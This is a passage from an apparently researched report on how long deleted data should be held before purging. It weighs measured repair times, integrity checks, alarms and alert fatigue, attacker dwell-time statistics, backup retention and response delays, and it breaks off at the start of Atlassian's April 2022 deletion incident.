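### Measured times to notice

Gaps between uses give an estimate of how long people should take to notice a deletion, but measurements of how long they do take are rare. The most useful published figures come from the early years of Wikipedia, whose complete editing history is public. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave analysed the history up to May 2003 in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (2004). They looked for mass deletions, defined as edits that left a page at least 90 percent smaller than its previous maximum size. They excluded redirects to other pages and edits by administrators. They then measured how long each version survived before another edit replaced it.

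| Type of edit | Number | Mean survival | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits to content pages | 618,502 | 22.3 days | 90.4 minutes |
| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 7.7 days | 2.8 minutes |
| Mass deletions with obscene text | 47 | 1.8 days | 1.7 minutes |

Half of the mass deletions lasted no more than three minutes, but a few lasted so long that the mean was more than a week, about 4,000 times the median. In the illustrative curve for choosing a window, the mean was only 8.5 times the median, so the real data has a far longer tail relative to its median.

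The mean and median are not enough to determine the right window. If survival times were lognormal, these figures would put the 95th percentile at about 1.6 days, and a 30-day window would cover 99 percent of mass deletions. But the mean and median could be the same if people fixed 90 percent within minutes and the other 10 percent lasted 77 days on average, with a constant chance of repair each day. The 95th percentile would then be about 53 days, and a 30-day window would cover 93 percent. Choosing between these estimates requires the full distribution, or at least its upper percentiles, and the published table contains neither.

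The means are also easily skewed. For the 47 obscene deletions, a mean of 1.8 days totals 85 days, so one page that nobody fixed for 12 weeks could account for almost all of it. Viégas and colleagues also found that many of the 3,574 mass deletions seemed well intentioned, so some may have lasted a long time because nobody thought they were wrong. The 47 obscene ones all looked malicious, which may partly explain why their mean is lower.

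The speed of the typical repair doesn't transfer to most other systems. Wikipedia's repairs were probably fast because editors were watching for changes. The site lists all recent changes in one place, and editors could ask for an email whenever somebody changed a page they cared about. Chance visits by readers are unlikely to explain the speed. Wikipedia had about 130,000 content pages and averaged 150,000 page views a day, so the average page had a visitor roughly every 21 hours. For chance visits to produce a median repair time of 2.8 minutes, the damaged pages would have had to be about 300 times as busy as the average, even if every visitor fixed the damage. Vandals may well prefer popular pages, but probably not to that extent.

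Repair was also very easy because Wikipedia kept every earlier version and let any visitor restore one, so these times include both noticing and responding. A private folder has no watchers and perhaps one regular user, who may have to ask an administrator for help. The shape of the distribution probably does transfer, with people catching most deletions quickly and a few lasting for a very long time. If some Wikipedia pages stayed damaged for weeks in full public view, it would be optimistic to expect a company's shared drive to have a shorter tail.

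Requests to restore files would be a closer match, but published work on them doesn't supply the missing evidence. *Deciding when to forget in the Elephant file system* (Santry, Feeley and colleagues, 1999) describes a system that keeps old versions of files so that users can undo their mistakes. It calls the holding window a "second-chance interval" and suggests a length of an hour, a day or a week. The paper uses file-system records to help decide which types of file need protection, but the length of the interval is a design choice and isn't derived from how long users take to realise a mistake.

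The backup company Keepit (2026) reported that 90 percent of the restores its customers made in 2025 were downloads of a single file. This suggests that small losses are much more common than disasters, although some of those downloads may have been tests. The figure doesn't show how long the files had been missing. Large enough datasets do seem to exist. Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar analysed more than a million weekly reports from 40,000 installations of a commercial backup product in *Identifying Trends in Enterprise Data Protection Systems*. Measuring the time to notice would require matching each restore with the date the file disappeared.

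Even a complete log of successful restores can't show that a holding window is too short. If an organisation purges deleted files after 30 days, every successful restore will have happened within 30 days, however slow its staff are to notice deletions. The evidence that the window is too short is in the requests that support staff had to turn down because the file was already gone. If the help desk records 95 successful restores and five such refusals, coverage is at most 95 percent, and the dates of those five deletions provide the first real information about the tail of long delays.

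## Scheduled checks and alarms

A program that checks every night for a rarely used file can reveal its loss by the next morning. Detection time then depends on the *check interval*, the time between runs. The organisation can choose this interval but has little control over how often people need the file.

### The delay that a check adds

If a check runs every T hours, the wait for the next run averages T/2 and can reach T. The check also takes time to run, and then somebody has to read the result. If a daily check takes three hours and someone reads the report within eight hours after it finishes, detection can take up to 35 hours. If responding takes another day, the holding window has to be at least 59 hours.

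This assumes that the check always finds the loss. If each run independently misses it with probability m, the reasoning behind West's inspection formula applies, and the share of losses found after n checks is

1 − m^n

If m, the chance that a check misses a loss, is 20 percent, two checks find 96 percent of losses and three find 99.2 percent. Three checks take up to three days if they run daily and up to three weeks if they run weekly.

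The average wait shows little of this difference. It is T/2 for the first check plus T × m/(1 − m) for any repeats, which comes to 0.75T when m is 20 percent. For a weekly check that is a little over five days, but an organisation that wants 99.2 percent coverage has to allow 21 days, plus the time to read the report and respond.

The window may also be too short to include the last check. If reading and responding take two days of a 22-day window, 20 days remain for weekly checks. Six in seven deletions then get three checks and the rest get two, so coverage is 98.7 percent.

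### Losses that a repeat won't find

As with repeated reviews, the formula fails if a check misses the same losses every time. If those losses are 20 percent of the total, coverage stays at 80 percent however often the check runs. An organisation can't detect this from a single run, so it has to plant some faults and run the check at least twice.

*Pocket Watch* describes a test of Dropbox's checks in which an engineer secretly corrupted data in a staging cluster, a large system for trying out new code. The checks quickly found every error except two, which the storage system had already repaired. Dropbox wanted such tests because its count of missing data was nearly always zero, and a broken check could also report zero. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate m, though. Even if a check finds all 20 of 20 planted faults, m could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

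A check for missing items also needs a list of what should exist, and the deletion may already have changed that list. One of Dropbox's checks went through an index of stored blocks, the pieces that make up users' files, and queried the storage machines for each one. If a bug removes both a block and its index entry, this check won't detect the loss. Another Dropbox check started from a separate record of users' files, which would still include the file the block belonged to.

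Neither check can help a user who deletes the wrong folder, because afterwards all the records show that the folder is gone. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the current files with an older list and judge which differences were intended. As Arvind and Liu describe them, Netflix's recurring audits look for data that should be gone but is still there, so they won't reveal a row that is wrongly missing.

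People who build a system can also repeat their mistakes when they write its checks, so Dropbox had someone from outside the project write one. This check sampled 1 percent of new blocks and tried to read them back after a minute, an hour, a day, a week and a month. If a bug destroys 300 random blocks, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent, but for a single lost block it is 1 percent. The gaps between reads also grow, so if a sampled block disappears on day eight, this check doesn't detect the loss for about three weeks.

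### When a full check takes two weeks

Most of Gmail's validators, programs that check stored data for inconsistencies, run daily. According to Google, Gmail's developers can count on them to catch, within 24 hours, bugs that make the data inconsistent. The largest validator has too much work for one day, so Google splits the work into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day.

An item deleted just after its turn may therefore wait up to two weeks for that check, longer than a seven-day holding window. If the response takes one day, the window leaves six days for detection. Even a validator that never misses would then catch only 60 percent of the losses that no other check can find if there are 10 parts, and 43 percent if there are 14. If it misses 20 percent of losses on each pass, reaching 99.2 percent coverage with 14 parts would take a window of about 43 days.

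Running every check daily can take a lot of computing power. Gmail's daily validators use a significant part of its computing resources, and at Dropbox verification made up more than half of the workload on disks and databases. Google recommends running a less rigorous check daily to catch the most disastrous problems, and more rigorous checks less often. The holding window then has to be long enough to cover the less frequent checks, unless the organisation is willing to lose whatever the daily check misses.

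Google also warns against checks that are too strict, because engineers abandon validation that keeps failing after ordinary software changes. It advises checking only for problems that would be devastating to users, such as a file that appears in a Google Drive folder but has no contents.

Another approach is to make the purge wait for the check. Dropbox's storage system moved deleted volumes to a trash area, where a program confirmed that every block in a volume had either been copied elsewhere or marked for deletion. Dropbox kept the volume for one more day in case that program had a bug, then destroyed it. With this design, a late check makes the window longer, whereas with a fixed window, a check that breaks down for two weeks can use up all the time people had to notice a loss.

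### Alarms on deletions

An alarm works like a check with a very short interval. An older rule in Elastic's *Microsoft 365 Unusual Volume of File Deletion* runs every five minutes and searches the previous 30 minutes of logs for a report that a user has deleted unusually many files. This schedule adds only minutes to the detection time.

After the Google Music bug, Google improved its alarms to detect similar runaway deletions before users did. It found that engineers are often reluctant to set alarms on deletion rates because each user's rate varies so much. It therefore recommends an alarm on the total rate across all users, with an extreme threshold such as ten times the observed 95th percentile.

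If a service has a separate alarm for each of its million users, and each alarm goes off by mistake once every 1,000 days, the engineers get 1,000 false alarms a day. With a single global alarm that has the same error rate, they get one false alarm every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

Because the threshold is high, the alarm misses slow losses. Suppose the 95th percentile is 100,000 deleted files a day, so the alarm goes off at a million. A bug that wrongly deletes 50,000 files a day won't trigger the alarm, but it will delete 1.5 million files in 30 days. Thresholds that adjust automatically can also adapt to a loss. Google Cloud gives the example of an alarm on AI usage that goes off when usage in the last ten minutes exceeds 25 times the average of the past week. If an alarm on deletions worked this way, a steady loss would gradually raise the average and look normal after a week.

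A global alarm also misses small losses of valuable data. If one user loses 5,000 family photos, the total hardly changes. UniSuper's private cloud might have counted as a single deletion. For databases, backups and other items that people rarely delete, an alert for every deletion makes more sense, much as a customer can set an alarm for attempts to use an encryption key pending deletion.

Microsoft's *Alert policies* describes both types for its office software. An administrator can choose an alert for every event, for a fixed number of events, or for unusual activity by one user or the whole organisation. Alerts for unusual activity don't go off for up to seven days, while the software establishes what is normal. A new policy of any type can take up to 24 hours to start working. AWS offers an alarm for unusual use of deletion commands, but its *Data Destruction* notes that the customer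 must have configured the relevant protection.

### Notices to the owner

Alarms for individual users are more practical if they go to the users themselves. A thousand false alarms a day would overwhelm a team of engineers, but each user in the example would get one about every three years. The user also knows whether the deletion was intended.

Microsoft sends such notices when an organisation deletes a departing employee's account, which starts the retention period for that person's OneDrive files. According to Microsoft's *Retention and deletion*, the employee's manager gets an email explaining that the files will be deleted at the end of the retention period. If the account has no manager on record, the email goes to a secondary owner, provided an administrator has entered one. A second email follows seven days before the deadline.

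The first email gives the manager the whole window to act. The manager can also learn of the problem long before anyone needs the files, but may not know that an important spreadsheet is among them. The second email helps people who put the task off or forgot about it. If copying the files takes two days, the manager has five days to read the second email.

Microsoft has recently redesigned these emails. Its *Simplified file transfer for departing employees* says they are now more noticeable, so people are less likely to miss them. Topedia's *Enhanced OneDrive process when employees leave the organization* (2026) reports that an administrator who repeatedly simulated a departing employee found that the new email contains the exact deletion date and a direct link to the files. The old one was plain text and said only "in 30 days".

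If a manager has a 60 percent chance of reading each of two emails, and the chances are independent, the manager has an 84 percent chance of reading at least one. But both emails go to the same inbox, and a manager who ignores the first will probably ignore the second. Sending the second email to a different person would probably help more than sending a third to the manager.

### What false alarms do to attention

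People stop paying attention to an alarm that is usually false. Maurin, writing for the software company Mergify, describes a daily job that deleted anywhere from a few thousand to several hundred thousand rows of expired data and kept setting off an alarm about the load on the main database. The team learned that the alarm was "just the purge job again" and stopped investigating. If the job had started deleting the wrong rows, the alarm would probably have looked much the same.

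Teams also deal with false alarms by adding exclusions, which tell a rule to ignore a particular program or situation. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) analysed nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. People added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

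Excluding a routine batch job from a deletion alarm is an obvious choice, but it could disable the alarm where the organisation needs it most, because batch jobs were a particular source of Google's worst sudden losses. It would be safer to exclude the job only up to its usual number of deletions and to give the exclusion an expiry date.

When wrong deletions are rare, even an accurate alarm will mostly flag correct ones. Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 deletion jobs a day and one of them is wrong. An alarm that catches 99 percent of wrong jobs and flags 1 percent of correct ones will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a main cause of alert fatigue and reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole groups of alerts or skim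 the queue by severity.

Many alerts are never investigated. In a Prophet Security survey of 250 security professionals, teams left an average of 28 percent of alerts uninvestigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute report that puts the share at more than half. A security software vendor commissioned that report, and Prophet also sells to security teams, so both companies had an interest in high numbers. But the workload is large. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), also sponsored by a vendor, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts.

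An unread alert has the same effect as a missed detection. If a check misses a loss with probability m and people ignore a share u of its alerts, the combined probability of a miss is 1 − (1 − m)(1 − u). The table uses m = 20 percent and assumes that each check produces a new alert, and that whether people read it doesn't depend on whether they read earlier ones.

| Checks within the window | Coverage if people read every alert | Coverage if they ignore 28% | Coverage if they ignore 50% |
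|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 96% | 82% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 92% | 78% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 95% |

With weekly checks, a team that ignores half its alerts would need about six weeks to reach 95 percent coverage, while a team that reads them all would need two. These surveys cover security alerts in general, and people may pay more attention to an alert about a deleted database. But people who have decided that an alert is harmless will probably ignore it every week, so repeating the check hardly helps.

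Reviewing every alert can increase the chance of missing a real attack. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models an analyst who is right 90 percent of the time. When this analyst reviews every alert instead of a small share, the probability that a false alarm leads to action falls from 12.6 to 0.7 percent. But the probability of detecting a real attack also falls, from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, because the analyst dismisses some real alerts.

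Using AI to filter the alerts can make this worse. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports that, in a simulated company network, a language model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it received but also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks.

Ranking alerts is less risky than dismissing them, because people can still reach the ones at the bottom. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts by features such as how rare they were and how many different types of alert affected the same machine. Averaged over eight datasets, a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent with ranking by severity alone.

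A ranking of deletion alerts should also account for the purge date. If two deletions look equally suspicious, but one volume will be purged in 48 hours and the other in 30 days, someone should read the first volume's alert before the other.

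## Malicious deletions and what attacker dwell time can tell us

Attackers often cover their tracks, unlike people who delete something by mistake. Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) found in *Ransomware Under Pressure* that attackers who encrypt files for ransom often also clear the event logs and switch off security software. The checks and alarms that would reveal a deletion may therefore fail during an attack. The closest published evidence on how long attackers go unnoticed is *dwell time*, the time from an attacker's first entry to the discovery of the intrusion.

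We can't set a holding window directly from dwell time, because dwell time starts when the attacker gets in and the window starts at the deletion. Suppose an attacker breaks in on day 0 and deletes a database on day 12, and the victim discovers the intrusion on day 14. The dwell time is 14 days, but the window only has to cover the *remaining dwell time*, which is the two days from the deletion to the discovery, plus the response time.

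Dwell time can change a lot without affecting the window. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) argues that advanced AI models cut attackers' timelines from weeks to hours. If the attacker in the example deleted the database on day 1 and the victim still took two days to notice, dwell time would fall from 14 days to three, but the victim would need the same window.

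Investigators may also discover an intrusion before they discover what the attacker deleted. For example, an attacker might delete a folder of old contracts on day 12, and investigators might discover the intrusion on day 14 but not notice the missing folder until day 20. The deletion then took eight days to detect, although the attacker's remaining dwell time was only two days. If the organisation pauses all purges as soon as it discovers the intrusion, before it knows what was deleted, the other six days don't use up the deletion delay.

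Dwell time ends when an attack is discovered, but the attacker may still have access after that. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' annual review of its cases, describes a customer that was slow to reset stolen passwords. Nearly a week after the first fraudulent emails, the attacker still had access and sent another round. If the attacker had deleted files then, the dwell time would not have indicated how long a deletion delay the customer needed.

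### What the published figures measure

Published figures for attacker dwell time range from two days to more than a year. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives Mandiant's median dwell times separately for intrusions that victims found themselves and those that outsiders told them about. Sophos analysed 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025.

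IBM's study covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (*India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026*, 2026). The times in the table come from SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

| Series | Cases | Measure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | All investigations | Median | 14 (11 the year before) |
| Mandiant | Victim found the intrusion | Median | 9 |
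| Mandiant | Outsider notified the victim | Median | 25 |
| Mandiant | Espionage | Median | 122 |
| Mandiant | North Korean IT workers | Median | 122 |
| Mandiant | BRICKSTORM | Mean | 393 |
| Sophos | All 661 cases | Median | 3 |
| Sophos | Customers Sophos was monitoring | Median | 2 |
| Sophos | Incident-response cases | Median | 5 |
| IBM | Time to identify a breach | Mean | 183 |
| IBM | Time to identify and contain a breach | Mean | 247 |

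The North Korean IT workers in these cases get remote jobs under false identities, so their "intrusion" is the time they are employed. Attackers install BRICKSTORM, a hidden program, on network devices that can't run ordinary security software.

IBM's 247 days include 64 days spent containing the breach. IBM's press release for the previous year, *IBM report 13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications*, explains that this period also includes restoring services. Only the 183 days before the breach is identified are comparable to dwell time. The 64 days aren't a good estimate of the response time for a deletion, since cancelling a deletion may take minutes while the wider clean-up takes months.

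IBM's 183 days is a mean and Mandiant's 14 days is a median, and a long tail alone could produce a gap of this size. A lognormal distribution with a median of 14 days has a mean of 183 if its σ is 2.27, only slightly more than the 2.07 in the illustrative curve for choosing a window. However, Mandiant and IBM study different victims, so their figures don't belong in one distribution.

The median dwell time also depends on which cases are counted. At Sophos, 69 percent of the cases came from customers whose systems it was already monitoring, and 84 percent came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. A year earlier, according to SecurityBrief UK, Sophos's median had fallen from four days to two because the company added monitored customers to its sample. That fall doesn't mean that organisations without monitoring had become safer.

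The rise in Mandiant's median from 11 days to 14 may have a similar cause. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes it to attackers getting better at evading defences. The report itself attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which would raise the median even if no attacker had become harder to find. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 percent, so this change probably explains at least part of the rise. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, warns that reports like these reflect the clients of the firms that write them.

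The start of an intrusion can also be uncertain. Sophos often found logs missing, partly because some firewalls keep them for only seven days by default, and others for only 24 hours. An investigator who relies on the oldest surviving trace may date the entry too late, which makes the dwell time look shorter than it was. According to Mandiant, organisations that keep logs for the usual 90 days can't tell how the attackers in a typical BRICKSTORM case got in.

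### How much time is left after the deletion

No published series appears to measure the time between an attacker's deletion and the discovery of the intrusion. In any single case, that time can't exceed the full dwell time, so if the dwell time was 14 days, the deletion was discovered within 14 days. But a median dwell time of 14 days doesn't limit how long the slowest cases take, and a delay meant to cover 95 percent of cases has to be long enough for most of those.

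Investigators could probably produce the missing series without much extra work. Sophos already reconstructs a timeline of each case, including when the attacker got in, copied data and was detected. Adding the time of the first deletion would be enough, at least where the logs survive. The results would have to separate deletions by what the attacker destroyed, because people discover the loss of a production database and of an old backup in very different ways.

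The nearest available substitute for the time between deletion and detection is the time between data theft and detection. Sophos reports that attackers copied data out about 79 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before detection. It doesn't say whether these are means or medians. If an attacker with that timing stole the data and then deleted it, the deletion would come less than two hours before detection. But these figures measure theft, so they don't rule out an earlier deletion that nobody had noticed.

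Attackers may well be able to delete things early in an attack. Sophos found a median of 3.4 hours between attackers getting in and first trying to break into Active Directory, which controls accounts and permissions on many Windows networks. If the attempt succeeds and they immediately use their new access to delete things, almost the whole dwell time comes after the deletion.

Ransomware groups need their victims to know about the damage to get paid. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attacker told the victim about the intrusion 44 percent of the time. The victim found it first in 41 percent of cases, and another outsider reported it in the other 15 percent.

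Attackers may reveal themselves only after they have deleted the data. Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a group that copied a company's data out of the cloud, deleted as much of the original as it could, and then contacted the company over Microsoft Teams to demand a ransom. In most cases like this, a deletion delay of a few days would probably give the company enough time to notice, provided the attacker couldn't shorten it. The delay would also have to leave the company time to respond.

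The deletion of backups and logs can go unnoticed, because people rarely use them and attackers have a reason to remove them quietly. Sadayappan and colleagues found that ransomware groups often delete backups before they start encrypting. In one case a single script did both, so the deletion probably came only shortly before the encryption. If an attacker instead deletes the backups three weeks before the encryption, the victim may not find out until it tries to restore them, and by then a two-week deletion delay would have ended.

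A ransom demand eventually alerts the victim to the deletion, but attackers who only want information have no reason to announce anything. Sophos says investigators often see them enter a network, copy data and leave without contacting the victim. Mandiant found that some of the most sophisticated attackers clear system logs to hide what they took. Nobody may need those logs until an investigator arrives after the intrusion is discovered, in which case detecting their deletion takes the whole remaining dwell time.

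Suppose an intrusion lasts 122 days, the median for espionage, and the attacker clears a log at a random moment during it. With a two-day response, a 30-day window would save the log 28/122, or 23 percent, of the time. For an intrusion of 393 days, it would save the log 7 percent of the time. Covering these cases would take a window of a year or more. Mandiant recommends sending logs to central storage immediately and setting an alert for when they stop arriving, which shortens the detection time instead.

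### Attackers who wait

So far, this report has not considered that an attacker can choose the detection time. Somebody who knows that an organisation keeps deleted backups for 14 days can delete them, do nothing visible for 14 days, and make the ransom demand on day 15, so that the victim learns of the deletion only after the purge. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that soft deletion of backups fails if the owner doesn't notice the deletion until the period has ended.

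Waiting is risky for the attacker, because someone may discover the intrusion in the meantime. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the probability that an attacker stays hidden through a window of W days is

2^(−W/M)

where M is the median time to discovery. The table uses three of the published medians as values of M.

| Holding window | M = 3 days (Sophos, all cases) | M = 14 days (Mandiant, all cases) | M = 122 days (Mandiant, espionage) |
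|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 14 days | 4% | 50% | 92% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 23% | 84% |
| 90 days | under 0.1% | 1% | 60% |

A month-long window would thus defeat most attackers of the kind Sophos sees but hardly any of the best-hidden ones. The chance that an attacker stays undetected past the window is probably higher than the table suggests, because the published medians include intrusions discovered only when the attacker announced them, which an attacker waiting for a purge won't do.

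The formula can use a median dwell time because it assumes the chance of discovery is the same every day. Under that assumption, the time left until discovery has the same distribution however long the attacker has already been inside. Full dwell time can correctly stand in for remaining dwell time only in this case.

The assumption is doubtful, though, since some intruders hide much better than others. Suppose half of all intruders face a 10 percent chance of discovery each day and the other half face 1 percent. The median dwell time is about 17 days. But of the intruders still undiscovered after 30 days, 95 percent belong to the well-hidden half, and the median time until their discovery is another 63 days. If one of them deletes something on day 30, a deletion delay based on the 17-day median would be far too short.

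It is unclear how many attackers would wait out the delay. Kutscher describes criminal groups as aiming for immediate impact, and Sophos thinks attackers now move about as fast as they can once they are inside. For a ransomware group, spending an extra month in each network means more risk and fewer victims a year. So a longer delay probably deters some attackers, even if it could not stop a patient one.

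A reliable alert protects backups better than a longer delay does. The NCSC advises setting the delay according to how often the owner checks the backups, and says a delay works only if the system also raises an alert. The owner has to be confident that the alert will arrive even if the attacker controls the organisation's systems, so an email to a mailbox the attacker could hijack isn't enough. If an administrator reviews the backups every 30 days and a response takes three days, the delay needs to be at least 33 days. If an alert reached someone within a day, a four-day delay would be enough.

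### The shortest window an attacker can choose

An attacker can also defeat a deletion window by shortening it before deleting the data. This is possible if the attacker takes over an account that can both delete data and change how long the system keeps deleted data. Against such an attacker, defenders can rely only on the *enforced minimum*, the shortest window that the system will accept from any account the attacker might control. If one of those accounts can turn the window off, the enforced minimum is zero.

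An intruder who schedules the deletion of an AWS encryption key can choose the seven-day minimum instead of the default 30 days, so an organisation should plan for seven. Suppose the response takes one day and the remaining dwell time follows the constant-chance curve with a median of 14 days. A 30-day period then leaves 29 days for detection, which is long enough in 76 percent of cases, while a seven-day period leaves six days, which is long enough in 26 percent.

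The attack that Microsoft investigated shows that a protection is weaker if an administrator can remove it. The attacker had gained full administrative control of the targeted company's cloud account. Some deletions failed at first because the company had locked certain resources and set immutability policies, which prevent anyone from changing or deleting stored files for a fixed time. The attacker then removed several of the locks and policies and continued deleting, but some data remained protected throughout.

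Microsoft doesn't explain why some policies held and others didn't. But Panther's *Detecting and Hunting for Cloud Ransomware Part 3* notes that once a customer locks an immutability policy in Microsoft's cloud, nobody can remove or shorten it, so the policies the attacker removed had presumably never been locked. Panther also lists an ordinary soft-delete setting for files, which customers can set to between 1 and 365 days. A company that chooses 365 days has a long time to recover from mistakes, but it should count on one day at most if an intruder has the right to change the setting.

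The attacker encrypted the remaining data and then deleted the encryption key. Microsoft's cloud keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the company could still recover it. In this case, the window worked against an attacker with full administrative rights. Because 90 days is only the default, an organisation should check the minimum the service enforces before relying on that number.

Microsoft's *Secure your backups, not just your data* recommends that backup products keep backups for a minimum time even if a properly logged-in user asks to delete them. The NCSC goes further and says that no customer account, including an administrator's, should be able to delete anything from the area that holds soft-deleted data. It also suggests that customers and providers agree in advance on a separate channel for exceptional deletions. An attacker would then have to compromise that channel as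 well as the customer's systems.

These rules protect the data, but an administrator still has to be able to log in to cancel the deletion. Mandiant has seen attackers lock organisations out of their own emergency accounts, so the response time has to include the time to regain access. If regaining access takes five days and the enforced minimum delay is seven, only two days remain for noticing the deletion and restoring the data. The NCSC recommends a way to regain access that doesn't depend on the company's own systems, such as a passphrase that the company keeps on paper and gives to the provider by phone.

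### Why backups have to reach further back

Full dwell time is the right measure for backups. An attacker who has been inside for two weeks may have altered files or left a hidden way back in, and the backups from those two weeks may contain both. Restoring one of them can let the attacker back in, which Mandiant calls a reinfection loop. To be sure of a clean copy, the organisation needs one from before the intrusion. If T is the full dwell time, R is the response time and b is the time between backups, it has to keep backups for

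B ≥ T + R + b

The last term is there because the newest clean backup may have been nearly b days old when the attacker got in.

In the example with entry on day 0, deletion on day 12 and discovery on day 14, suppose the response takes three days and the organisation makes daily backups. The holding window has to be at least five days, two for detection and three for the response. The backups have to go back 18 days to include one made before the break-in. If the attacker had broken in 100 days earlier but deleted the database on the same date, the backups would have to go back 118 days and the window would still be five days.

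Espionage cases require much longer retention. With monthly backups and the same three-day response, a 122-day intrusion requires about 156 days. In an example from the NCSC, an owner keeps daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year. That would be enough for the median espionage case but not for a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length. When the owner discovered that intrusion on day 393, the oldest backup would date from about four weeks after the attacker got in.

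The NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them. If a system keeps the latest 30 backups, an attacker can make it run 30 corrupted ones in quick succession and push out every good copy. Keeping each backup for 30 days avoids this weakness, as long as the attacker can't change the setting.

A company that restored a backup from 122 days ago would lose four months of work. Soft-deleted data is more recent, but it includes any changes the attacker made before the deletion, so the company can't trust it without checking it. Mandiant recommends a separate recovery environment where staff can clean and check restored systems before putting them back into use. A company with both the old backup and the soft-deleted data could restore its recent files from the holding window, compare them with the backup and investigate the differences. This work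 is slow, and the estimate for R needs to include it if the purge date is still approaching.

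## Responders, nights, weekends and holidays

The response time, R, which the formulas so far use as a single number, is the total time taken by several steps. Somebody has to confirm that the deletion was wrong, find whoever owns the data, reach a person with the authority to cancel the deletion, and get that person to do it. The cancel command may take seconds, but the other steps depend on people who may be in a meeting, asleep or on holiday.

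### From knowing to cancelling

Confirming the mistake could be part of either detection or response, so an organisation can include this step in either D or R, as long as it counts it exactly once.

Finding the owner can take a long time in a large company. *DeepTriage* (2020), which describes a system for assigning incidents at a cloud provider, notes that there can be hundreds or thousands of teams to choose from. Incidents often go to the wrong team and then pass from one team to another. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) cites a finding that such mistakes can make the fix take up to ten times as long.

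Response time also depends on the report's priority. *DeepTriage* describes a system that pages an engineer for a serious incident but typically has a target of two to three days for the lowest class. If a support agent files a report of a missing folder in that class, a 48-hour holding window may end before an engineer reads it.

Incidents that people report may also take longer to fix than those that monitoring software detects. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's AI services with those in its other cloud services in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. People reported 38.3 percent of the AI incidents and 13.7 percent of the others, and the AI incidents took 72 percent longer to mitigate on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the delay to human reports, which often led to incidents being reassigned between teams.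 But nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which could also explain the slower repairs.

Most of these steps can wait until after the cancel command. If a cancelled deletion turns out to have been correct, the organisation can delete the data again, but nobody can reverse a purge. The person on duty could therefore put a hold on any suspicious deletion and leave others to find the owner and decide whether the deletion was wrong. If confirming takes two hours, finding the owner six and reaching a manager four, holding first cuts R from 12 hours to a few minutes. The hold should end automatically after, say, 14 days, or the organisation will accumulate data that its owners wanted deleted.

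Those 12 hours are also working hours. If the work starts at 15:00 on a Friday in an office open from 09:00 to 18:00, it ends at 18:00 on Monday, 75 hours later.

### When the copying has to finish in time

In some systems, one command cancels the purge of every item. Responders only have to run that command before the deadline, and the restoration can take weeks. In other systems, the purge stays scheduled while people copy items out, so they have to finish the last copy in time.

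Restoring a billion files by copying them takes 100 hours at Google Cloud's estimated rate. If a script deletes them all within minutes and each file has to be restored before a seven-day window ends, responders have to start copying within 68 hours. If a single command could cancel the deletion, they could wait until hour 167.

Responders have more time if the deletion was slow, because the files deleted last also expire last. If the script took 50 hours and the responders restore the files in order of their purge dates, they can start as late as 118 hours after the first deletion. If they restore them in random order, they still have to start within 68 hours to be sure of saving everything.

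A full recovery from an attack often takes longer than a week. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders. According to ITWeb's *AI-enabled attacks*, the survey found that 55 percent of organisations recovered within a week and 83 percent within a month, while 3 percent took more than three months. If an organisation's data were safe only after a full recovery, a 30-day window would be too short in about 17 percent of cases, even if everyone noticed the attack on the first day. This estimate is pessimistic because recovery includes much more than copying data.

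### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian, which makes project-management software, found the cause of a mistaken deletion in 75 minutes and then took almost two weeks to reverse it (Atlassian, 2022).

On Tuesday 5 April, engineers intended to remove an old app from customers' sites. The team that requested the removal supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of the app's, and the deletion command accepted either kind without a warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, with no holding window.

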